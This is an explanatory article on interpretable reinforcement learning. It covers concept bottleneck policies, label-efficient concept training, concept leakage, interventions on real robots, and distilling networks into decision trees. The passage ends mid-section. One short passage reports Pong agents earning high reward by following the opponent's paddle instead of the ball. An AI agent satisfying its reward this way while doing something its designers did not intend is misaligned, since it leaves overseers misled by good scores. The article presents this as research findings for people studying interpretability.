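# Human-readable concepts, neural policies and the trade-off between interpretability and reward in reinforcement learning

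## Policies, rewards and concepts that people can read

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, which actions earn it the most reward. The program, called the agent, interacts with an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, and responds with an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In most current work the policy is a neural network whose workings nobody can follow. Researchers in interpretable reinforcement learning look for policies that people can read, but they often worry that a readable policy will earn less reward.

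Much of the evidence comes from old Atari video games. In Pong, one of the simplest, the agent moves a paddle up or down to hit a ball past an opposing paddle, which the game's own program controls. The agent earns +1 for each ball it gets past the opponent and −1 for each ball it misses, and a game's total runs from −21 to +21. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of −21 for a policy that moves at random. A single frame does not show which way the ball is moving, so researchers usually supply the last few frames as the state.

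One reward on its own is a poor guide to action, because the paddle movement that wins a point comes many frames before the point. The agent therefore tries to maximise its return, the total reward over time, with later reward usually discounted. For a policy π that starts in state s, the expected discounted return is

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. E stands for the average over whatever is random in the environment and the policy, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a worked case. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, and the same reward after 17 steps counts for 0.84, so the agent has a reason to hurry. With γ = 0 it would care only about the very next reward. A γ below 1 also keeps the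 sum finite in a task that never ends.

The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knows the action values of the best possible policy can act optimally by taking the highest-valued action in every state. If each action has the same value in one state as in another, the two states can share a description without any loss of reward, so a few words may be enough to describe a state.

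### Why the policy is usually a neural network

When a task has few states, the policy can be a table with one row per state. An Atari screen, at 160 by 210 pixels, can show too many pictures to list in a table, so the policy is usually a function with many adjustable numbers, such as a neural network. This function gives sensible outputs for screens the agent has never seen. Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the output to the next layer. Deep reinforcement learning uses networks with many layers.

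Ye and colleagues attribute the popularity of neural networks to their performance. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add that networks are easy to train because an algorithm can compute, for all weights at once, which small changes would improve the policy.

Anyone with the file can print out a neural policy's weights, but no single weight stands for "the ball" or "go up", and a weight's effect on an action depends on the values of thousands of others. Software can mark the pixels that most influenced an action, but as Delfosse and colleagues point out, these importance maps don't explain why those pixels mattered.

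### The concept policy

One remedy is to make the policy pass through a stage that people understand. A concept is a feature of the state that has a meaning for people, such as an object's position or "the door is open". A concept policy has the form

π(s) = f(g(s))

The concept predictor g turns the raw input into concept values, and the action selector f turns those values into an action. In Pong, g takes in the last few frames and outputs the positions of the ball and the paddles, and f uses those positions to output up or down. f never receives the score display or the colours. If two screens have the same concept values, the policy treats them alike, even if they differ in a thousand pixels.

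Researchers choose which concepts go on the list, and teams have chosen very differently for this one game. Ye and colleagues use seven numbers: the ball's two coordinates, its two velocities, and the paddle's velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). They leave out the opponent's paddle, so their agent cannot react to it. Delfosse and colleagues include the opponent and add relational concepts, which are computed from two or more objects, such as the distance between ball and paddle. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, turn positions, velocities and offsets into 228 candidate yes-or-no tests, such as "is the paddle's height above 0?", from which an algorithm picks a subset.

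The design comes from image classification. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the older idea of predicting human-specified concepts first, then predicting the answer from those concepts alone. Versions from around 2009 were less accurate than networks that went straight from pixels to answer, which left the impression that readable concepts reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model graded arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. Its typical error was 0.418 on the grading scale, slightly lower than the 0.441 of a standard network. In the second, a model identified bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The best concept version got 19.9% of the birds wrong, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

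The bottleneck also let people intervene. A radiologist who sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set that concept to "absent" and see how the grade changes.

In their bird model, f was a single linear layer. Each attribute raises or lowers each species' score by a fixed amount, so a person can look up how much black wings count towards "crow". In their x-ray model, f was a small neural network with three layers. Both are concept bottleneck models, because the definition puts no condition on f.

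Researchers extended the approach to reinforcement learning within a few years. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) splits the policies of cooperating agents in this way. It illustrates the benefit with a collision between two agents, whose concept values may show which one had the other's position wrong. Control is harder than classification in at least one respect, because an agent's concepts have to separate states by what happens later, not just predict a label. Raman and colleagues give the example of a grid world where the location of a locked door is useful only to an agent that can first get the key.

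### What the concepts settle and what they leave open

The disagreement over readable policies turns on a short argument:

1. In a concept policy the action depends on the state only through the concepts. The concepts therefore fix what the decision can depend on.
2. The concepts do not fix how f combines their values.
3. The combination that earns the most reward may be complicated.
4. So f may have to be a neural network, and the policy is then readable only in part.

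Step 1 is true by construction if two conditions hold. First, the policy must choose actions from the concepts alone. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "hard" models, which do this, from "soft" ones, which also pass some unlabelled numbers to the action selector. Only hard models fit the definition above. Second, the concepts must mean what their names suggest. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the concepts learned by image models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, so a unit labelled "bone spur" may respond to something else. Some experiments on games avoid this problem. Delfosse and colleagues, for instance, take object positions from a tool that works them out from the game's memory, but a robot with a camera has no such tool.

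Step 2 follows from counting. Seven yes-or-no concepts can take 2⁷ = 128 combinations of values. If f can map each combination to up, down or stay, there are 3¹²⁸ (about 10⁶¹) possible action selectors, all with the same list of concepts.

The empirical dispute is over step 3, and much depends on the word "may". A Pong policy that moves the paddle towards the ball's current height takes one line to write down. A policy that works out where the ball will arrive after bouncing off a wall, and whether the paddle can get there in time, has to combine positions and velocities in a way that is awkward to state as a list of simple tests. How much more reward the second policy earns depends on the task, and nobody can determine it from the list of concepts.

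Step 4 needs the most care because "complicated" does not entail "neural network". A very large set of explicit rules can be complicated too. The conclusion also applies only to a designer who insists on the highest reward, and one who would accept slightly less may find a simple f good enough. Still, common practice matches the conclusion. Ye and colleagues use a network with two layers of 64 units for f. Raman and colleagues say they chose smaller or structured networks to encourage interpretability, but for Pong their f has two layers of 256 units, with 65,536 weights between those layers alone. A person can read the inputs to such a policy but can't realistically read the rest.

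### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask for an "interpretable" agent may be asking any of three questions that need separate answers: which factors matter to its decisions, how it combines those factors, and whether the resulting behaviour is what anyone intended.

A Pong agent whose only concepts are the positions of the ball and both paddles cannot be reacting to the score. But it may not use all of these concepts. The function f, which maps concepts to actions, could ignore the opponent's paddle or rely on little else. To find out, someone has to read f or, if f is a network, change one concept at a time and see whether the action changes. These interventions show how the agent behaves in particular states, but they do not reveal the general rule it follows.

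A policy can use readable concepts and earn a high return without doing what its designers intended. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents can score well at Pong by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Every concept in such a policy is understandable, and the high return does not reveal the problem. A person who could read f would see the dependence on the opponent, but would still need to know what the designers wanted before calling it a fault.

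### Trees, distillation and simulatability

The standard example of an f that people can read is a decision tree, which chooses its output through a series of yes-or-no tests, normally on one feature at a time. In Pong, a small tree could move the paddle up if the ball is more than three pixels above it, down if the ball is more than three pixels below it, and otherwise keep it still. *ConceptTree* (2026) uses decision trees for robot manipulation. Each test compares one concept with a learned threshold, and the tests along the path to an action serve as the explanation for that action.

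Trees are harder to train by reward than neural networks, so researchers often obtain them by distillation, in which they first train a network and then train a simpler policy to copy its actions. Delfosse and colleagues produce their readable action selectors this way.

Whether a tree is readable depends on its size. The usual measure is simulatability, or how easily a person can work through a policy by hand and arrive at its action. The term comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, carry out every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human limits leave only so much room for disagreement. He also notes that, for a tree, the standard can mean following one decision or understanding the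 whole policy. A tree with ten questions before each action takes ten steps to follow, but it can have 1,024 different endings, and few people could hold all of those in mind.

Lipton concludes that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. This matters for distilled policies. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, observe that trees often have to grow deep to reproduce what a network does. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of models for prediction tasks, limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. Kohler and colleagues knew of no comparable work on measuring readability in reinforcement learning, and no tool for comparing, say, a tree with a short program. In what follows, a "readable policy" is a concept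 policy whose f is also simple enough for a person to follow. Deciding whether f is simple enough is partly a judgement.

### Four responses

Researchers draw four conclusions from this. Some keep a neural network for f and hold that readable concepts already give people most of what they need. Others want the whole policy to be readable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems, lists this among the field's major challenges and asks whether it is possible without losing performance. A third group compromises by using readable rules to choose among neural networks that each carry out a skill, such as grasping or walking. A fourth group would leave the network unrestricted and have people explain it after training.

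## The case for readable concepts with a neural network choosing the action

Researchers who use a neural network for the action selector f accept that nobody can read it, but they value the concepts because people can check and correct them. If the agent mistakes a closed door for an open one, an operator can see the wrong value and overwrite it. Because f is flexible, the policy should lose reward only when the list of concepts omits something the task needs or when the concept predictor g gets the values wrong.

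### Teaching a network what the concepts mean

A network that learns from reward alone has no reason to make its seventh unit stand for "distance to the nearest opponent". *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds a second training signal. While the agent practises, a program with access to the true state supplies the correct value of every concept, and the learning algorithm adjusts f and g together to reduce

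L = L_RL + λL_C

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the policy favours actions that turned out better than expected. L_C is the concept loss, which measures the gap between predicted and correct concept values. For a numerical concept, it is the squared error, so a predicted distance of 0.5 adds 0.04 to the loss if the true distance is 0.3. For a categorical concept, such as which opponent to chase, the loss grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct category.

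The number λ sets how much concept accuracy matters relative to reward. At λ = 0 the concept names would mean nothing, and at a very high λ the network would predict concepts well but learn little about winning. Ye and colleagues include λ when they restate the method, but the original combines the concept and reward terms without weighting them, which is equivalent to λ = 1.

Zabounidis and colleagues tried this on a game of tag between two teams of simulated robots. One team tries to reach a goal, and the other, which the researchers trained, defends it by tagging attackers at close range. The defenders' concepts were the relative position and orientation of each opponent, which opponent to pursue, whether that opponent is within tagging range, and whether the attackers are sweeping left, sweeping right or moving at random. With two robots a side, defenders that acted only on these concepts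 won 83% of games, while defenders with a standard network won 19%. With five a side, they won 78% and 31% respectively.

The gain is surprisingly large, given that acting only on concepts restricts the policy. Such a policy cannot beat the best possible policy that has all the information, so the advantage must come from easier training. The concept network learned from labels which features to extract, while the standard network had to discover them from wins and losses. The researchers had also designed the concepts to be sufficient for this game. The experiment is good evidence that teaching the right concepts can help an agent learn, but it doesn't show how a standard network would perform if it trained well.

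### Getting by with fewer labels

The joint loss needs correct concept values for every state the agent meets in training, often millions of them. A simulator can supply these for free. For a car's camera, somebody would have to label the images. Ye and colleagues designed their algorithm, LICORICE, to need far fewer labels. In Pong they allowed it 5,000 labelled states, spread evenly over five rounds. Each round has four steps:

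1. The current policy plays the game, and the algorithm keeps each state with probability 0.1 until it has 4,000. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so skipping most of them gives a more varied sample.
2. Five separate concept predictors learn from the labels gathered so far and make predictions for the new states. The algorithm requests labels for the 200 states on which the five disagree most, retrains them, and repeats this until it has spent the round's 1,000 labels.
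3. The algorithm trains g on all the labels from this and earlier rounds.
4. It freezes g and trains f by ordinary reinforcement learning. The improved policy starts the next round.

For a concept with categories, disagreement is 1 minus the share of predictors that chose the most popular answer. If three of the five predict "door open" and two predict "door closed", the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, and if all five agree it is 0. For a numerical concept, the algorithm uses the variance of the five predictions. In both cases, it uses labels where the predictors disagree most, because those labels can improve the predictors most.

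Labels must be collected over several rounds because the agent visits different states as it learns. An agent that moves at random rarely gets through a locked door, so labels collected at the start would cover little of the room beyond. Ye and colleagues tested the method with each part removed in turn. With a single round, reward on a pole-balancing task fell from 100% of the maximum to 53%. Without the random skipping, reward on a key-and-door task fell from 99% to 78%. When the algorithm no longer chose states by disagreement, reward on an obstacle-avoidance task fell from 99% to 58% and varied greatly between training runs.

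The full method came close to the maximum in all five of their environments:

| Environment | Concepts | States labelled by LICORICE | States labelled in joint training | LICORICE reward | Reward with GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 4 | 500 | 4 million | 100% | 6% |
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal) | 12 | 300 | 4 million | 99% | 83% |
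| DynamicObstacles (reach a goal past moving balls) | 11 | 300 | 1 million | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing (Atari) | 8 | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% | 22% |
| Pong (Atari) | 7 | 5,000 | 10 million | 100% | 13% |

The joint-training column gives results for the method of Zabounidis and colleagues, adapted to a single agent. It scored between 97% and 100%, and LICORICE matched it with 1/2,000 to 1/13,000 of the labels.

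In these percentages, 100% is the reward of a policy that received the true concept values, not the reward of an unrestricted network. In Pong and PixelCartPole this makes no difference, because that policy earned the highest score the game allows. In Boxing it scored 86 out of a possible 100. A network with access to the whole screen might score higher, but that would not show up in this comparison.

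High reward also doesn't guarantee that the concept values are right. With 1,000 labels in Pong, the policy earned 99% of the maximum while g got 65% of the concept values wrong. Even with 5,000 labels, the error was 24%. These rates are high partly because the ball's position along one axis has 176 possible values, and a prediction one step away counts as an error. Such small errors may not matter for f, but they do matter for the argument for concept policies, which depends on a person being able to look at the concept values and learn what the agent is responding to.

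The labels in the main experiments came from the games' source code or memory, as a substitute for a careful human annotator. Ye and colleagues also tried labels from GPT-4o, which did fairly well on the two grid worlds and badly elsewhere. In PixelCartPole it could locate the cart and the pole but not estimate their speeds, which requires comparing several frames. In Pong it got 87% of the values wrong. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so these results are a poor guide to what current models could label.

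Some evidence suggests that a network can also learn everyday concepts from robot data. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) put a concept layer inside a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will change. Its concepts included whether a bowl or cup is present and whether the robot has grasped an object. On a set of robot manipulation tasks, its mean accuracy was 91.9%. This is encouraging for g, although recognising objects in recorded data is easier than using concepts to choose actions.

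### Correcting the agent by hand

The most impressive result for concept policies comes from a test on real robots. Zabounidis and colleagues trained tag-playing policies entirely in simulation, then ran them on four small wheeled robots in an area six feet square. The real robots accelerated and turned differently from the simulated ones, and the concept policy won only 25% of its 20 games. When a program corrected every wrong concept value at each step, the win rate rose to 95%.

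Correcting the concepts was enough because the errors were in g and the action selector, f, still worked. Nobody had retrained f or looked inside it. With an ordinary network, there would have been no obvious place to intervene. The standard policy won 35% of its games on the real robots, but it did so by driving in circles and tagging constantly, whatever its opponents did.

A program that corrects every concept at every step helps the agent much more than a human operator could. Partial corrections were less reliable. Correcting only position and orientation gave a win rate of 80%. Correcting tagging range and target as well, but not the attackers' strategy, gave 60%. With 20 games per setting, the difference is four games and could be chance, but the researchers suggest a plausible cause, which is that correcting some concepts made the strategy predictions worse. An operator who corrects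 one visible mistake therefore cannot assume that the agent will do better.

In other tests, correcting concepts raised reward more consistently. Ye and colleagues damaged their concept predictors on purpose, for example by changing each category to a random value with probability 0.2. Reward dropped sharply, then recovered as they restored more of the concepts, starting with those that helped most. Raman and colleagues corrected randomly chosen concepts in a pole-balancing task. Correcting half of the concepts raised reward by 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%.

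Interventions can also show how an agent behaves when nothing has gone wrong. When Zabounidis and colleagues set the strategy concept to "left", the defenders moved left to meet an attack. Setting the range concept to "within range" made the defenders tag far more often. Both changes were what a person would expect from the concepts' names.

Niko Grupen used the same technique to study teamwork in the dissertation *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*. If an agent performs worse when given wrong information about a teammate, it must have been relying on that teammate. Otherwise, it was probably working alone. In a game of capture the flag, this method revealed two roles that had emerged in training without anyone assigning them, which the team's win rate alone would not show. One agent performed worse only when Grupen altered its concepts for the attacking opponent and its own team's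 flag, which marked it as a defender. Its partner, the attacker, depended on the concepts for both opponents and both flags.

### What the action selector still hides

All of these tests treat f as a black box with labelled inputs. Ye and colleagues' appendix on limitations discusses labelling errors, better ways to pick states for labelling, and the difficulty of choosing concepts, but it doesn't mention that f is a neural network nobody can read. Elsewhere they warn that people may trust a flawed decision because the model seems transparent. An unreadable f whose inputs have familiar names seems a likely way for that to happen.

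How hard f is to interpret depends heavily on the number of concepts. In CartPole, one of the examples from Raman and colleagues, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. An algorithm picked three concepts from 12 yes-or-no candidates, such as whether the cart's position is above some threshold. The network for f has two layers of 64 units and about 4,500 adjustable numbers, but three yes-or-no concepts have only 2³ = 8 combinations. A person can feed each combination to the network and record how likely it is to push left. The resulting eight-row table is the same policy in a form anyone can read, so the objection to a neural f barely applies to a policy this small.

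In Pong, a quarter of the 228 candidate concepts is 57, and 57 yes-or-no concepts have 2⁵⁷ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁷) combinations. A computer writing a million rows a second would need more than 4,500 years to finish a table with one row for each combination.

Most of those combinations never occur in play, since a ball cannot be both above and below the paddle. In 200,000 steps of Pong, Raman and colleagues found only 1,951 distinct combinations of all 228 concepts, and a subset of 57 concepts can't produce more. Someone could print a table with 1,951 rows and look up any state from that sample. But few people could say what general rule the rows follow, and the table would have no row for a situation outside the sample, which is where people most need to know what the agent will do.

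Interventions test one case at a time, so they don't fill this gap. A single Pong state allows 57 changes to one concept and 1,596 to a pair of concepts. Changing one concept at a time can also mislead. Suppose f moves the paddle up if the ball is above it or heading upwards. In a state where both are true, changing either concept alone leaves the action the same, so a person could conclude that neither matters. Averaging over many states helps, but it shows only how a concept tends to affect the action, and a person may want a rule. Zabounidis and colleagues concede that their concepts "do not provide full transparency" into how the policy decides.

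Defenders of using a neural network to choose the action can reply that many users never need the general rule. A robot operator may only want to know why the robot just stopped, and "it detected a person ahead" is a useful answer even if nobody can write down the whole policy. This argument seems right for diagnosing particular errors, but it is much less convincing for someone who has to approve the robot before it goes into use.

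### When concept values carry extra information

Another problem with the list of inputs is concept leakage, in which f receives information that a concept's name does not describe. A concept called "door open" should indicate only whether the door is open. In practice, g often outputs a number such as 0.83, and f may respond differently to 0.83 and 0.97 even though a person would read both as "yes". Leakage occurs if the difference between those numbers depends on something else in the image.

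The joint loss can encourage the network to encode extra information in its concept values. Suppose the agent would earn more reward by knowing how far away a key is, but the list has no concept for that. Training can shift the "door open" value slightly according to the key's distance. This raises the concept loss a little, but it can raise the reward enough to lower the total loss. A larger λ increases the penalty for this shift but does not rule it out.

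LICORICE provides less opportunity for leakage. It freezes g while f learns, so training f for reward cannot change the concept values. For concepts with categories, it also passes only the most likely category to f and discards the probabilities. This second step does not apply to the pole-balancing task, whose concepts are continuous numbers.

Raman and colleagues also train g first, but they leave its outputs unrounded "to preserve information". In Pong, the raw output for "is the paddle's height above 0?" probably grows as the paddle gets higher, so f may be able to estimate the height from what looks like a yes-or-no answer. The eight-row table in the CartPole example above also reproduces the policy only if f receives true yes-or-no values. With unrounded outputs, f receives three continuous numbers, so no finite table can cover every case.

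One way to test whether a selector uses only a concept's meaning is to replace a predicted value of 0.83 with 1 and leave everything else unchanged. The model already predicted "yes", so the meaning is the same, and a selector that uses only the meaning should give the same answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies this test to image classification. For models with automatically generated concepts, substituting the model's own rounded predictions lowered accuracy, and substituting the correct labels lowered it by a similar amount. The corrections did harm because they removed the unrounded numbers on which the final step relied. The experiment did not involve agents, but nothing about the mechanism is specific to images. It undermines one of the main attractions of concept policies, which is that people can correct a concept's value, because this isn't safe if f uses the value for something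 besides its stated meaning.

### Adding channels without names

Some designers openly give the policy information beyond the listed concepts, in case the list is incomplete. The "soft" policies of Zabounidis and colleagues do this with unnamed numbers. When the researchers removed position and orientation from the list in two-a-side tag, the concept policy's win rate fell from 83% to 23%. Adding 23 unnamed numbers raised it to 51% on average, though this varied widely between training runs.

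But the policy is harder to explain, because the remaining concepts took up only nine numbers and most of what f received had no name. To stop the unnamed numbers from duplicating the concepts, the researchers used whitening, a transformation that removes linear correlation between the two groups. They applied it only partially because stronger whitening made training unstable. Even complete whitening would allow some duplication. For example, if a position is distributed symmetrically around zero, its square is uncorrelated with it, even though the position determines the square.

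An operator also cannot correct a number that has no name. On the real robots, correcting the concepts raised the fully named policy's win rate from 25% to 95%. The policy with unnamed channels won 10% of its games without corrections and none with them. The researchers conjecture that a policy becomes less interpretable as the unnamed part grows, but they have not yet tested this properly. In this game, at least, naming the missing concepts worked better than adding unnamed channels, for both reward and explanation.

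### Concepts that people name afterwards

Someone has to know what the missing concepts are before they can name them. In two projects from 2026, the machine finds its own concepts and researchers study them afterwards.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, trained teams of agents to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit and observes only its surroundings. Each agent has 16 concept slots, and each slot holds 16 numbers. Training requires the slots to retain enough information to reconstruct the agent's observation, and it uses no concept labels. The researchers then measured how strongly each slot affects each part of the reconstruction, and on that basis gave eleven slots names such as "enemy unit 1 tracking" and "self-state". On most maps, the teams won at least as often as those using other leading methods, so the slots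 did not seem to reduce reward.

In a battle of three units against five, the unmodified team won all ten test games. The researchers switched off one slot at a time and played ten games for each. The team lost every game without either the slot for the agent's own state or the slot for the third enemy. It won one game without the slot for movement direction, and nine without the slot for either teammate.

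These tests show that the slots matter, but they are weaker evidence that the slots are named correctly. All five enemies were the same type of unit, yet the team lost every game with the third enemy's slot switched off and won seven with the fifth's switched off. The third enemy may have been more important in these battles, or its slot may do more than track an enemy. The naming procedure can't distinguish between these explanations because it matches each part of the observation to one slot, regardless of what else that slot contains. Each slot holds 16 numbers, which leaves plenty of room for information its name doesn't cover (leakage). Switching a slot off replaces those numbers with 16 others that also depend on what the agent has observed, rather than emptying the slot.

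Sun and colleagues do have more direct evidence for one of the names. They followed the slot for the first enemy through a full game. The slot's activation fell as that enemy moved away, rose as it came back, and dropped sharply when it died. A similar check on every slot, over many games, would make the names much more convincing.

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) went further and left the concepts unnamed. The method takes a trained network, sorts its internal responses to game positions into 64 clusters, and trains a new policy that receives only the number of the current cluster. On a 7×7 Go board, changing the cluster number by hand changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 tests. Some clusters mattered far more than others. Playing random moves in cluster 16, which covers 15% of positions, cut the win rate from 100% to 52%, while doing the same in cluster 47, which covers 33%, cut it only to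 91%.

Since f receives one of 64 numbers, a readable table with 64 rows can reproduce it, much as eight rows reproduce the CartPole policy. The concepts are the unreadable part of this design, which is the reverse of the usual problem. Someone who reads that row 16 favours a certain move still doesn't know what the positions in cluster 16 have in common.

The new policy won 99.1% of its games, compared with 98.5% for the original network, but the opponent was too easy to beat for this to be strong evidence that the clusters preserve performance. Pravetz found that another agent, whose network put every position in the same cluster, won 98% of its games with what amounted to one fixed strategy. In a harder test, the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as for random play. Pravetz attributes this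 to the clusters grouping frames that looked alike but had the ball moving in different directions, which left the policy unable to tell when to move the paddle left or right.

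## The case for a policy that is readable from end to end

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that when the stakes are high, designers should use a model that people can follow from input to output whenever they can find one, rather than settle for one that is only partly readable. She adds that they should not assume such a model will perform worse.

### Why naming the factors is not enough

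*Interpretable Machine Learning*, by Rudin and five colleagues, compares three estate agents. The first prices a house without giving reasons, and the second says that the price depends on the roof and back garden but doesn't explain how. A more useful agent would show the prices of comparable houses and how much the roof and garden added or subtracted. Rudin and her colleagues used the second agent to illustrate maps of the important pixels in an image, but a concept policy with a neural f has a similar limitation, because people can see the concepts but not how f uses them to choose an action.

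Rudin and her colleagues see little need for readable models in advertising, or where a person can check the result afterwards, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart in a scan. The need is greater in a self-driving car, because after a crash someone has to find out what went wrong.

Their claim about performance is more contested. *Interpretable Machine Learning* finds "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability" when the whole process of building and repairing a model is counted. People who can read a model notice faults in its data, and fixing those faults makes it more accurate. COMPAS, a proprietary program that influences bail, parole and sentencing decisions across the United States, seems to be no more accurate than a decision tree that tests only a couple of variables. It can need more than 130 inputs, which leaves plenty of room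 for typing errors. More generally, many problems have a large number of quite different models that fit about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple.

Rudin and her colleagues concede that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be extremely small. Much of their evidence also comes from tabular data, where each input means something on its own, such as a patient's age, and neural networks generally have no advantage. In a concept policy, f receives this kind of input. Once g has turned the screen into positions and distances, a neural network may do little better than an interpretable model.

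That inference is weaker than it looks, partly because the evidence comes from predicting labels in fixed datasets, while an agent's actions change what it sees next. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) also reports that the strongest models for tabular data are still ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees. Few people could make sense of hundreds of trees, so a problem that doesn't need a neural network may still need a model that people can't read. Rudin and her colleagues, however, hold that a single tree can match an ensemble on many problems if an algorithm optimises the whole tree, which the usual methods don't do.

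"Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges" reported in 2021 that there were "currently no general interpretable well-performing methods for deep reinforcement learning" that would make an agent's actions or intent transparent. It argued that the problem would probably be harder than prediction, because an agent has to gather its own data and often learns only much later whether an action was good. It also noted that failed attempts are hard to interpret. An earlier project had turned neural policies into short readable programs, which earned slightly less reward than the networks. The programs may have done worse because they only approximated a network, or because no good simple program existed. Researchers have since developed better ways to find readable policies and proved that good ones exist for one class of tasks.

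### Copying a network into a tree

The simplest way to distil a network into a tree is to train the tree on recorded games played by the network, called the expert. In Pong, for example, a small mistake by the tree may then put the paddle somewhere the expert never moved it. The tree has no examples of what to do there, so it makes a worse mistake.

An algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", deals with this by letting the tree play and recording what the expert would have done in the states the tree reaches. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added weights to the method and called the result VIPER. It repeats the following steps:

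1. The expert plays a batch of games in the first round. In every later round, the latest tree plays instead.
2. For each state in those games, the algorithm looks up the expert's action, whatever the tree did, and adds the pair to the data from earlier rounds.
3. It gives each state s the weight w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). V(s) is the return the expert can expect from s. The second term is the return if the agent takes the worst possible action now and the expert takes over afterwards.
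4. It draws a new training set from the data, picking states in proportion to their weights, and fits a new tree.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. DAgger follows the same loop without the weights, so every state counts equally.

Suppose the expert expects a return of 0.9 in each of two Pong states. In one, the ball is far away, and even the worst movement lowers the expected return only to 0.88. In the other, the ball is about to reach the paddle, and the worst movement lowers it to −0.9. VIPER weights each state by the size of this drop, 0.02 and 1.8, so it picks the urgent state 90 times as often. Because a small tree can't copy everything the expert does, the weighting helps it use its few tests on the states that decide the point.

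Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why counting a student policy's errors in copying an expert can mislead. The highest reward is through a side exit near the left end. The right end gives almost as much reward, and the left end gives none. The expert walks left and takes the exit. A student that always walks left agrees with the expert in every state but one, yet it misses the exit and gets no reward, but a student that always walks right gets nearly the maximum despite disagreeing with the expert almost everywhere.

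The ideal measure is how much return each of the student's choices loses, and Bastani and colleagues prove that these losses add up exactly to the student's shortfall. VIPER's weight is cruder because it treats every mistake as if the student had chosen the worst action, but the algorithm can compute it before building the tree. The weights would not help in the corridor, because every square on the way has an action that ends the game with no reward, so all these squares get the same weight.

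The weights made the tree for Pong much smaller. The expert was a network that won every test game 21–0. VIPER matched it with a tree of 769 nodes, where a node is either a test or a final action, while DAgger needed 7,967. A VIPER tree with 127 nodes scored 20, so the last point took about six times as many nodes. In a version of the pole-balancing task, a tree with a single test earned the maximum reward. For a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, the tree earned 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes.

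Nobody can hold a tree of that size in mind, but Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted policies that a computer could check. They built a simple version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent, and VIPER found a 31-node tree that played it perfectly in tests. They used a logic solver to look for any starting position from which the tree would lose. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers located the bad decision, added one test at the top of the tree and ran the solver again, which proved that the repaired policy never loses. Each check took under five seconds. The original network did not have this fault, but they could not tell whether it had others.

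VIPER's trees may also be larger than necessary. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they do not achieve the best available balance of size and performance. This is probably because VIPER uses CART, a standard method that chooses one test at a time and never revises an earlier one. In a small classification task from *Interpretable Machine Learning*, CART's tree had 16 leaves and was right on 69% of new cases, while an algorithm that optimised the whole tree found one with 9 leaves that was right on 73%. A poor result from a distilled tree therefore doesn't prove that trees are poor policies.

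Rudin and her colleagues class VIPER, which extracts a decision tree from a trained network, with the methods that explain a network after training. That label fits if designers keep running the network and use the tree to explain it, in which case the explanation may be wrong. If they run the tree instead, the tree is the policy and so describes it exactly, and the remaining question is how much less reward it earns than the network.

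### Training the tree on the reward itself

A distilled tree is trained to copy a network rather than to earn reward. If the tree is too small to copy the network everywhere, the closest copy may not be the best small tree for the task. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, present SYMPOL, a method that trains a tree directly on reward.

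Decision trees are hard to train with the small adjustments used for neural networks, because the result of a yes-or-no test usually stays the same when the test changes slightly. If the ball is ten pixels above the paddle, moving a threshold from 3.0 to 3.1 pixels doesn't change the result. Earlier researchers blurred the tests, so that a state went partly down both branches. These "soft" trees can be trained this way, but each of their tests mixes several features, and someone has to convert them into ordinary trees afterwards.

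SYMPOL keeps the tests sharp and blurs only the calculation of the adjustments:

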